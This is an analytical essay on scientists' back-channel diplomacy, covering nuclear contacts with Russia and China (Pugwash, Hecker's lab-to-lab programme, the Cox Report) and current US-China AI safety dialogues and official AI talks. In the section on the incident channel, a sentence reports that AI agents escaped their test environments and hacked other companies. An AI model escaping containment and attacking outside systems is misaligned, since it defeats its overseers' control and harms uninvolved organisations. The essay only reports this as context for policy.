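Hecker (2023), in *Epilogue*, writes that almost 25 years after the Soviet collapse, none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex had come true. Nobody had stolen or sold a weapon, only small amounts of material had gone missing, and few scientists had taken their knowledge abroad. Hecker helped to run the laboratories' programme, and nobody can know how much would have gone wrong without it. Russian guards and scientists did most of the daily work, and Congress paid for a much larger programme to dismantle and secure Soviet weapons.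 But better locks, alarms and accounting help prevent theft, so the laboratories probably prevented some.

Private groups could not have done this work, because they lacked the money and had no right to enter stores of weapons material. They also lost much of their earlier role. Cochran found that organisations like his had more trouble dealing with the Russian government under Boris Yeltsin. Once Hecker and Mikhailov were meeting directly, he says, "we were no longer needed". Few people minded this while the official contacts were going well.

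Official permission mattered more when relations between the governments broke down. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, Washington restricted contacts between the laboratories, and at the end of the year Moscow ended most of the joint work on securing nuclear material. Hecker argued that the two countries had to keep co-operating to preserve what they had achieved and to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. He and his Russian colleagues had known each other for more than twenty years by then, but none of them could let the others into a weapons laboratory without permission from their governments.

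## What happened in the contacts with Chinese nuclear scientists?

Chinese scientists attended Pugwash until 1960 and stayed away for the next twenty-five years. In the 1990s the American and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together, but China stopped in 1999, after a congressional committee accused it of stealing American warhead designs. Universities and academies continued to hold meetings, and some of the same Chinese weapons scientists took part.

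### Zhou Peiyuan leaves and returns

Zhou Peiyuan, a theoretical physicist at Peking University, was the only Chinese participant at Lac Beauport in 1958 and led a delegation to Moscow in 1960. In a chapter of Kraft and Sachse, the historian Gordon Barrett writes that Chinese foreign affairs officials selected, prepared and debriefed Zhou, much as the Soviet party handled Topchiev's delegations.

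By the autumn of 1960 these officials had turned against Pugwash. They thought Soviet, American and British interests dominated it, and they had sent the delegation to Moscow mainly to keep up the appearance of an alliance that was falling apart. They also liked Eaton, who wanted the West to deal with Beijing. When Rabinowitch and his colleagues publicly distanced themselves from Eaton that September, Chinese officials took it as a sign of "reactionary" American influence and were still citing it in 1962. China was also starting to build its own bomb, which gave it little reason to discuss a test ban.

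Invitations went unanswered, so the organisers tried personal contacts. Their best contact was Dorothy Hodgkin, an Oxford chemist who won the Nobel Prize in 1964 and had first visited China in 1959. In 1965 she and Alexander Rich, an American biophysicist, planned an informal meeting in Ghana, where Hodgkin's husband worked for President Kwame Nkrumah's government and she knew the Chinese ambassador. Ghana's academy of sciences would send the invitations, and nobody would use the name Pugwash. A coup overthrew Nkrumah in February 1966, before the meeting took place. Barrett doubts that Beijing would have agreed anyway, because the Americans wanted to discuss Vietnam and China's first nuclear test, in October 1964.

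The Cultural Revolution then cut most remaining ties. Hodgkin saw Zhou in Beijing in 1972 and became president of Pugwash in 1975, but letters were a poor way to reach him because officials handled his foreign mail. When she encouraged him to attend the 1977 conference, he replied that he was too busy with the "Educational Revolution".

Zhou was franker in person. On 13 July 1979 Martin Kaplan, by then Pugwash's secretary-general, arranged to run into him in the canteen of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Zhou took Kaplan aside, ostensibly to explain that he had no time to meet, and they talked for less than eight minutes. Zhou thought returning to Pugwash would cause great difficulties for the moment, but that China might soon come to one of the large conferences. He did not expect Beijing to join special meetings on disputes such as that year's war between China and Vietnam. He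 thought quiet conversations at physics conferences, preferably between two countries, had a better chance.

China returned in 1985, at a conference in Campinas, Brazil. Zhou, by then in his eighties, brought Huang Zuqia, a physicist who had worked on the Chinese hydrogen bomb, and an official from an organisation with ties to the party's foreign affairs department. The Chinese embassy sent an observer. Barrett describes the return as part of a state peace campaign before the United Nations' International Year of Peace in 1986. China's relations with Moscow had also been improving since 1982.

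Hodgkin's friendship with Zhou gave Pugwash someone to ask when Chinese policy changed. The friendship did not itself bring China back, since Beijing had kept refusing to return during earlier years of it. After the policy changed, Pugwash offered Zhou a seat on its council, and he helped to organise its 1991 conference in Beijing.

### The academies' talks

CISAC, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, began meeting Chinese scientists in 1988. Its partner, the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, had close ties to the weapons programme. Hu Side, who took part, became head of the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) in 1994. CAEP designs China's nuclear weapons, mostly at Mianyang in Sichuan province, and has a theoretical institute in Beijing. CISAC's members at various times included Panofsky, Garwin and Michael May, a former director of Livermore.

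The meetings covered international security broadly. The two groups also compiled an English–Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms, which they published in 2008. The glossary was a modest result for twenty years of talks, but it was useful to people who had to discuss deterrence or verification through interpreters. The meetings are harder to link to any particular Chinese decision. The historian Zuoyue Wang concludes that scientists can effectively promote arms control discussions, but notes that technical and political questions in this field are difficult to separate.

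### A visit to Lop Nur

Contact between the American and Chinese weapons laboratories began through basic physics. In July 1978 a Chinese delegation toured Los Alamos, which ran a large accelerator for basic research. The visitors included Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, who had worked in Copenhagen in the 1960s with Ray Nix, later a theorist at Los Alamos. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes Yang as the main go-between for the two weapons programmes until 1994, although few people even in China knew of his links to the bomb.

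At a Washington banquet in January 1979, Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, told a Chinese guest called K. C. Wang that he was interested in "defense science". The guest was Wang Ganchang, who had led the experimental work on China's first bomb, and their conversation led to an invitation to visit China. Agnew had left Los Alamos by the time he went. He insisted on seeing Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, and in 1982 he became its first Western visitor.

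Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home some rock for Los Alamos to analyse. His hosts asked for help with electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, the subject Brennan had raised with Artsimovich twenty years earlier. The US Energy Department refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

Five more Americans went to Lop Nur in 1990. Two were weapons scientists, and the other three were connected with foreign intelligence, which the Chinese knew. AFSA, the association of American diplomats, reports that what American visitors learned about the depth and geology of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the size of Chinese tests. The Americans collected this intelligence with their hosts' permission. When Chinese weapons scientists asked to see the Nevada Test Site in 1994, the Energy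 Department refused, although a Soviet delegation had toured the site in 1988.

### Permission for a joint programme

In February 1994 Yang brought Hu Side and General Qian Shaojun, a senior figure in the weapons programme, to the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, went to China the next month. He was already helping the Russian laboratories guard their nuclear material and wanted to know whether China had the same problem.

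In May he wrote a proposal for Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy, in which he said that Chinese warheads were apparently not "one-point safe", meaning an accident that set off the explosive at a single point might cause a nuclear explosion. In July Robert Einhorn of the State Department authorised contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories.

Before Hecker's next trip, Yang told him that he could deal directly with Hu and CAEP if he came as a scientist, but had to go through the military commission in Beijing if he came as an official. There should be "no mixing". Hecker went as a scientist that October, with four colleagues, and learned that Hu could approve foreign visits and work with foreign scientific institutions himself. He learned only later that China had tested a nuclear weapon that same week.

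The American laboratories had less freedom. Hecker wanted to start with basic science, which he thought was the best way to build trust, and the Chinese suggested subjects such as lasers, shock waves and computational physics. But the State Department limited the programme to arms control, nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Officials from six agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Council, supervised it. In January 1995 the three American directors proposed a programme within these limits, and CAEP accepted.

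Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist who handled Chinese affairs there, describes the precautions in a chapter of *The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford critique by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999). Chinese visitors stayed out of classified areas, except for courtesy calls at the director's office. Counterintelligence staff checked the visitors in advance, briefed Americans before they travelled and questioned them when they returned. The Americans brought their own interpreters and spoke English in China even if they knew Chinese. Even at its peak, the programme paid for the equivalent of only two full-time scientists at each American laboratory, and each country covered its own costs.

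### What the laboratories did together

The programme began with workshops, including one in Beijing in August 1997 where American scientists explained how their laboratories helped their government decide which nuclear technology to bar from export. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, reports that eighteen CAEP scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. The Chinese government issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week, so the workshop cannot have prompted them, but it may have helped the scientists apply them. A CAEP representative said that his colleagues knew the critical technologies and that "the government has to listen to us".

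The largest project was a demonstration in July 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, near Beijing, which did civilian research. The scientists equipped a vault-type room containing real nuclear material. Chinese instruments measured the material, while American sensors and software controlled the entrance, displayed alarms and kept the accounts of the material. They wanted to show Chinese officials and plant managers that the parts could work as a single system. CAEP and the three American laboratories also wrote a primer on the subject in Chinese and English.

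The Chinese side turned down a project that came closer to its secrets. In 1996 the Americans suggested jointly analysing seismic records of mining explosions to help tell them from nuclear tests. CAEP said this was outside its work. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's tests, worried that the data could reveal how large those tests had been. The worry was sensible, because the Americans had needed the same kind of local data to work out Soviet yields at Semipalatinsk.

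By late 1998 the joint steering committee had nevertheless identified seismic work with the same institute as a possible next step. It also wanted to discuss how inspectors might work under a test ban and how to verify an end to the production of material for bombs.

### China and the test ban

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, in September 1996. The laboratory programme came too late to explain much of this decision. In March 1994, four months before Einhorn's authorisation, Du Xiangwan, CAEP's vice-president, told Hecker he was certain China would sign after a few more tests. The workshops began only in 1996 and the joint projects in 1997. Di Capua thinks the treaty negotiations had made CAEP's leaders interested in arms control.

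China also finished the tests it wanted before signing the test ban treaty, so it gave up less by signing. Hecker cites the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, who counts seven Chinese tests between 1992 and 1996 and argues that they were essential for modernising the arsenal. The test during Hecker's visit demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads, which later made it possible to put several on one missile.

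The visits may have helped in a smaller way. In October 1994 the American and Chinese scientists compared plans for maintaining their weapons without testing, and CAEP's experts may have been reassured that Los Alamos expected to succeed. Older contacts could have mattered too. Du had represented China at Pugwash seminars, knew Panofsky and von Hippel, and published a book on the science of arms control in 1996. This shows that he knew the American arguments, but not that they changed his mind or his government's.

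### The Cox Report and Wen Ho Lee

In June 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October the committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese "walk-in", someone who approached the CIA uninvited, had given the agency a classified Chinese document with information on the W-88, a compact warhead for American submarine missiles.

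The committee completed the classified Cox Report on 3 January 1999. On 6 March the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist at the laboratory. A public version of the report followed on 25 May. Physics Today (1999) found that both the report and the press tended to exaggerate China's nuclear capability.

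Prosecutors charged Lee in December with transferring restricted information to an easily accessible computer, but not with giving it to China. They persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail, arguing that his release would endanger the nuclear balance. Lee later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised when releasing him. In September 2000 the *New York Times* admitted that its coverage had fallen short. The espionage accusation was never proved, but Hecker still considers Lee's security violations egregious.

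### The Stanford critique

Johnston and colleagues answered the Cox Report in December 1999. Panofsky wrote the chapter on nuclear weapons.

| Cox Report | Stanford critique |
|---|---|
| China stole design information on every warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles | The public report discusses only two warheads in any detail, and most of the evidence on the W-88 came from one walk-in |
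| The stolen secrets put China's design information on a par with America's | China's existing weapons were much less advanced |
| China would use the information in its next generation of warheads | No responsible designer would deploy a new design without nuclear tests, which China had promised not to conduct |
| No country had deployed a neutron bomb, one of the designs China allegedly stole | The United States had deployed three types |
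| Security at the laboratories did not meet even minimal standards | There had been real lapses, but the report did not define the standards |
| The laboratory exchanges were a route for secrets to reach China | The report gave no evidence, and officials had controlled the exchanges from the start |

These critics had interests of their own. Di Capua was defending a programme his laboratory had helped to run, and Panofsky had worked with Chinese physicists for decades. Panofsky's argument about testing is stronger for the future than for the past, because the walk-in's document showed that China had information on the W-88 by 1995, and China went on testing until 1996. It therefore had a chance to try out what it had learned.

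A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the director of central intelligence in April 1999, gave a better account of the espionage. It concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying, including basic design information on the W-88, and that this had probably speeded up its work. But it thought China was more likely to have used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. American intelligence could not determine how much China had gained from spying and how much from publications, contacts with foreign scientists or its own research. An American may therefore have said too much to a Chinese colleague, but no public evidence ties a leak to the laboratory programme.

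A presidential panel under the former senator Warren Rudman supported the Cox Report's criticism of security. It agreed that the Energy Department had resisted reform for years and, according to the Arms Control Association, accused the department of "bureaucratic insolence". But the panel disagreed with the Cox Report on other points.

In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky complained that the committee had not weighed the losses against what the United States gained from scientific exchange. Hecker thinks that Chinese visitors were more interested in how American laboratories worked than in particular designs, and that CAEP later rebuilt itself along American lines. If he is right, even lawful visits helped China develop a stronger weapons laboratory, and a full account would have to include that loss even though it involved no stolen secrets.

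### Who ended the programme

China was the first to cancel contacts. In February 1999, the institute that had run its nuclear tests told the Americans that joint work on the test ban would have to wait. The China Institute of Atomic Energy postponed a visit by American officials. Sha Zukang, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, withdrew from a meeting at Sandia because he thought the presence of a Chinese official at an American weapons laboratory would inflame passions further. Congress and US agencies also strongly discouraged contact, and China soon ended all work with the Energy Department's laboratories.

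Hecker tried to revive the programme when he saw Hu Side in Beijing in January 2004. Hu was willing, but General Qian wanted a letter from a senior US energy official stating that the past co-operation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get the Bush administration to accept the word "legal" but not "beneficial".

Qian's reasons for setting the condition were partly personal. Many Chinese people had believed the Cox Report's claim that the country's weapons depended on stolen designs, and the scientists who had built them felt humiliated in front of their friends and families. Hu told Hecker that the report had hurt both him and Qian. The Obama administration did not write the letter either. In 2014 Zhang proposed resuming the exchanges with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered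 by Lingering Suspicions* (2014), but the direct programme has never resumed.

The two sides had also wanted different things. Hu said only about 100 of CAEP's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related subjects. Most of the others maintained nuclear weapons, and CAEP was more interested in sharing basic science. An apology for the Cox Report would not have resolved that difference.

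### The contacts that survived

Civilian work recovered fairly quickly. American nuclear regulators kept meeting their Chinese counterparts, and in 2005 the Energy Department's laboratories held another demonstration at the China Institute of Atomic Energy. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics they helped secure or remove radioactive sources near the venues. In 2016 China opened a nuclear security training centre in Beijing that it had developed with American help. Both governments could see a practical benefit in this work, which did not require CAEP to deal with American weapons laboratories.

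CAEP's scientists also kept meeting Americans through CISAC and through John Lewis, a Stanford political scientist who had written a history of the Chinese bomb. Hecker retired from Los Alamos in 2005, joined Stanford and resumed regular work with Hu and his colleagues. Hecker still had the knowledge he had gained as a laboratory director, and the Chinese scientists still belonged to their country's weapons establishment. But because a university was now inviting them, nobody had to reopen the official programme or say whether it had been beneficial.

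These meetings could be technical. Hecker visited North Korea every year from 2004 to 2010 and compared notes with Chinese weapons experts in Beijing after each trip, which helped both governments judge the North Korean programme. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes further joint work between 2014 and 2020, in which participants analysed possible acts of nuclear terrorism and discussed how to trace nuclear material to its source.

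University meetings still depended on the Chinese government, which severely restricted foreign travel by the Chinese participants after 2013, and most of the meetings moved to Stanford's centre at Peking University. The meetings also had limited influence on policy. *Taking Stock*, Brad Roberts's 2020 review of Track 1.5 nuclear talks, found that the talks had improved each side's understanding of the other's terms and doctrines but had not produced lasting policy changes or greatly reduced mistrust.

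The surviving contacts could not replace access to the weapons sites. Hecker believes that China's civilian institutes passed on better ways of guarding nuclear material to CAEP, but he cannot be sure how much its weapons sites adopted, because the American laboratories lost their direct connection to CAEP in 1999.

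## How do Western and Chinese AI scientists meet now?

Western and Chinese AI scientists meet mainly in small private dialogues, much as physicists did at Pugwash. Most Western participants are professors, and very few work for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments also resumed official talks on AI, last held in 2024. Economic officials lead these talks, and public accounts of them name no scientists.

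### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

IDAIS is the series most like Pugwash. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley convened it with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the meetings, takes no money from AI companies, which protects it from one version of the suspicion that Pugwash drew by taking Eaton's money.

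The participants talk for a few days and publish a joint statement.

| Meeting | What the participants asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Compulsory registration of powerful models, independent audits, and immediate shutdown of any system that crosses agreed red lines |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
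| Venice, September 2024 | An international body of AI safety authorities, evidence of safety from developers, and funds for research on safety and verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety evaluations, red lines that countries can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |

Much of this is domestic regulation, which a government could adopt without waiting for a treaty. The Oxford group also wanted governments to monitor large data centres and track AI incidents, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The group asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

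The Venice proposals depended more on co-operation between states. Gardels prints them in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Developers would have to give their own government a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause harm. The new international body would ensure that every country adopted a minimum set of precautions, and countries could bar those that refused from their markets. The scientists also wanted research on ways for one state to check another's claims about AI safety, through audits, software records or features built into chips. They pointed out that trusted verification methods had made international agreements possible before.

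The Beijing statement praised the scientific and governmental co-ordination of the Cold War, but the Oxford statement did not mention the period. Gardels, who edits the magazine of the institute that co-hosted the Venice meeting, goes much further than either and credits Pugwash with influencing treaties including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the ABM Treaty. He presents IDAIS as a similar effort. The evidence that Pugwash influenced those two treaties is weaker than he suggests.

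Gardels also argues that only disinterested scientists who know the technology "from the inside" can correct the influence of the companies racing to deploy it. But it is hard to be disinterested and still have inside knowledge, because a professor with no stake in a company may never have seen its newest models. Rotblat had a similar limitation, since his inside knowledge of bombs dated from the war.

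### Who came from the companies

None of the nineteen people who signed the Oxford statement listed a job at a leading AI company. Four worked at Chinese institutions. Some company staff attended the next two meetings, more from China than from the West. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed in Venice. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who was also a professor at New York University, signed in Venice too, and was the only signatory across the three meetings who listed a post at a leading Western developer.

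Several other Chinese participants came from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, non-profit institutes that train their own large models. The Shanghai laboratory helped host the 2025 meeting, and its director, Zhou Bowen, took part. The best-known Western guest there was Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had left Google in 2023. China was sending people who still built the systems, the counterparts of working weapons scientists in the Cold War, while most Western participants had left industry or had always worked at universities.

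It isn't clear why. Western companies may have worried about trade secrets or about criticism at home, or the organisers may have preferred independent scientists. Some company employees may also have attended without signing.

Company researchers were much more visible in Singapore in April 2025, when about a hundred people met alongside a large machine-learning conference. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended, as did Chinese academics. The participants wrote the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities on assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy ones and controlling them once they are in use. Company employees probably found this easier to support than a call to regulate their employers. The list is also harder to connect to any government decision, because the participants were mainly telling other researchers what to work on.

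### Access to officials

IDAIS has had good access to officials, at least in China. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the organisers reported that the officials were enthusiastic. The Shanghai group had similar meetings. In Venice, the scientists spent a day with policymakers and other experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. An official from Singapore's media regulator signed the Venice statement, so IDAIS has sometimes been closer to Track 1.5 than Track II.

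Topchiev's dealings with Khrushchev showed that access is not the same as influence. The scientists at Oxford asked governments to track AI incidents, and the Venice group wanted plans for reporting them. In 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for such reports. This resembles the "close correspondence" that John Maddox noticed between Pugwash papers and official talks in 1964. In both cases the match is weak evidence of influence, because other people were making the same proposals and governments had their own reasons to adopt them.

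### Brookings, Tsinghua and the other private series

The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, has run a dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua University for seven years. Two of its American participants, Ryan Hass and David Edelman, who had both worked on policy in the US government, described it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a United Nations conference in Geneva. Edelman had just appeared on stage there with Xiao Qian, his Chinese counterpart in the dialogue and deputy director of a Tsinghua centre on international security.

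The participants in such dialogues are former officials and outside experts, according to Hass. Neither he nor Edelman mentions participants from AI companies, although Edelman stresses that the private sector invented AI with help from academics and that no state has a monopoly on it. The Study Group of the 1960s had a similar gap, because Doty and Wiesner knew how Washington thought about missiles but did not build them. Unlike most former officials, though, they had access to secrets as advisers.

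Edelman thinks such meetings are useful because people can explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". He says officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion on a single subject. But deniability also makes the meetings' influence hard to prove, since a government that adopts an idea doesn't have to say where it came from. Hass admits some of the meetings seemed to make no progress.

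The incident channel shows how hard it is to credit a dialogue with a policy. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, summarises what Chinese experts published around the time of President Trump's visit to Beijing. The day before Trump arrived, Xiao listed several narrow areas where the two countries could co-operate, including communication about AI incidents. Four months later, the two countries agreed to communicate about incidents. Xiao belongs to a long-running Track II dialogue, which could claim the agreement as a success, but Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed incident reporting in the same week as Xiao, and IDAIS had discussed it years earlier. By September, AI agents had also escaped from their test environments and hacked other companies, which probably persuaded officials more than any essay did.

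Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, has counted twelve Track II dialogue series between China and the West, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who works on AI safety. When many of these began, the two governments had formally discussed AI risks only once.

Before the September summit, Kimmel asked two groups to rate twelve possible subjects for official talks. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and the other was six people involved in Track II work on AI safety. Both groups thought co-operation valuable, but the former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every subject.

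The survey had thirteen respondents, mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, so it can't establish much about either group. The gap is still plausible, because someone who volunteers for private talks is likely to believe in them, while someone who negotiated for a government has seen agreements fail. Kimmel cites the 2015 promise by both countries not to support the theft of trade secrets by hacking, which neither could enforce.

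Kimmel also wants the governments to move closer to the "margins" of the Track II meetings, which suggests that officials had kept some distance from them. By contrast, the State Department used to brief Americans who went to Pugwash.

Foreign institutions can now also deal with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025 as a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had founded to test models. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so foreigners who deal with it will meet some of the same people as at IDAIS, including researchers who train large models but few, if any, from private companies. CnAISDA could give scientists' ideas a more regular route into the Chinese government, but there is no clear example of this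 yet. When the American and Chinese governments announced their own dialogue, they gave CnAISDA no public role.

### The official dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in May 2024, under President Biden. Hass calls the talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. Later that year their leaders nevertheless agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. The governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years.

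Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the purpose was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. He said the talks might begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months. By early September the Americans also wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026).

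The talks took place in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, opposite Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence at the end. China's commerce ministry later called the talks the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

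The negotiators proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the mistrust around the proposal, including accusations that AI technology had been stolen.

Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match except in two details. The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would be "by November". The Chinese government called it the AI Dialogue and said "in November". Both promised a bilateral channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the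 summit, though analysts thought its working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

A formal channel between governments can be of little use. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. As of mid-November 2026, neither government had said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

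In Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentator from an account with ties to state television thought the two sides still had to agree on what counted as a major risk, and then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if one side kept quiet. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations explained that there had been very little time in September. The commentator had also interviewed a former OpenAI engineer and core participants in Track II talks, so private participants were reaching the Chinese media, though not necessarily the negotiators.

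### The round due in November

On 10 November Bessent said in a speech that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release. This would be a subject for specialists, and company researchers know more about it than Treasury officials do.

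The leaders met on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication on the security risks of AI and for humans always to keep control of it. Trump listed super intelligence, energy and farm products as areas for more co-operation. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which he called very important (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account contains only the general point about human control.

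Neither account mentions a round of the AI dialogue. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin ran a column by Gilad Abiri about what the dialogue should discuss next, and a caption still described the round as due that month. By early December there was no public report that the round had taken place. Officials could have met without announcing it, or talked about AI in Shenzhen without calling the talks a round.

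It is also unclear whether any scientists have attended the talks. The Chinese report of the September talks names only Bessent, Greer and He, none of whom is a scientist. Delegations usually bring advisers, though, and some of them may have had technical training. At the Geneva talks of 1958, by contrast, scientists led the delegations. Kimmel has suggested that Washington at least ask AI companies, academics and safety organisations for written comments, as it did before setting up a new board on trade with China.

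### Permission to leave China

China now restricts foreign travel by some of the people such talks would need. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, summarises a Bloomberg report from May that people doing "advanced AI work" of strategic importance must get official approval before going abroad. The rule covers founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. It is unclear which jobs and levels of seniority it applies to.

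Beijing had long held the passports of some academics, public employees and managers of state-owned companies. After 2013 it had also severely restricted travel by the Chinese nuclear weapons experts who met Hecker and other Americans. Applying such controls to private AI companies was new, but the authorities had already shown that they would enforce them. That spring they ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China, and stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving the country.

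The apparent aim is to protect trade secrets and keep talent at home, and Nusca does not report that anyone had to miss a safety meeting. But officials could use the same approval requirement to decide who attends one. Zhipu's chief scientist, for example, signed the IDAIS statement in Venice in 2024, and someone in that position might now need official permission to make the trip. A government that controls foreign travel can send only the researchers it trusts, as the Soviet Union did when it sent Artsimovich but not Sakharov.

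The Chinese state already had other ways to influence who took part. Many of the regular Chinese participants work at public universities or government-backed institutes, and Fu Ying, who has attended several IDAIS meetings, is a former vice foreign minister. There is no public evidence that Chinese scientists arrive with directives, as the Soviet delegates to Lac Beauport did with twelve pages of them. But historians learned about the Soviet directives only from archives that opened decades later, so a Western participant today would be unlikely to know if the Chinese scientists had similar ones.

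The organisers can avoid the travel rule by meeting in China, where two of the first four IDAIS meetings took place. The nuclear experts did the same after 2013, and this worked because the Americans who came were mostly retired or based at universities and could decide for themselves whether to go to Beijing.

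## What would change if Western AI researchers became cleared government staff?

A Western AI scientist invited to a safety meeting in Shanghai now needs a visa and, at most, an employer's permission. If the scientist worked in a secret government programme, officials would decide whether to allow the trip, would review the slides beforehand and might ask afterwards about the people there. No Western government has taken over a frontier AI developer, but the United States has increased its control over its leading AI companies since 2025. People in other fields already follow the rules that would apply to cleared AI researchers.

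### Steps towards state control

In 2024 a congressional advisory commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, but nobody has started one. The nearest official programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. Under it, the Energy Department, which owns the American weapons laboratories, builds AI systems for scientific research. AI companies work with the department but remain private.

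In June 2025 the US Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels, including Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Andrew Bosworth of Meta. They agreed to advise the Army part-time and kept their jobs, much as Wiesner and Doty kept their university posts, though Weil and Bosworth managed products and engineers rather than doing research.

Several politicians want the public to own part of the AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on them, payable in stock, and Trump showed interest in a similar idea, according to Semafor's *Debatable*. In June 2026 Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, warned other technology executives that the push to nationalise AI laboratories had momentum (Fortune, 2026). Partial government ownership would not necessarily require anyone to hold a security clearance.

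Full public ownership might not require secrecy either. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose turning the two companies into something like national laboratories if investors abandon them. Researchers would earn civil-service pay, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water utilities. Schneier and Sanders want the models to be open and the work to emphasise scientific co-operation. Such a laboratory might send more people to Shanghai than OpenAI does now. Researchers would need clearances if the government instead nationalised the companies because it regarded their models as weapons or intelligence tools.

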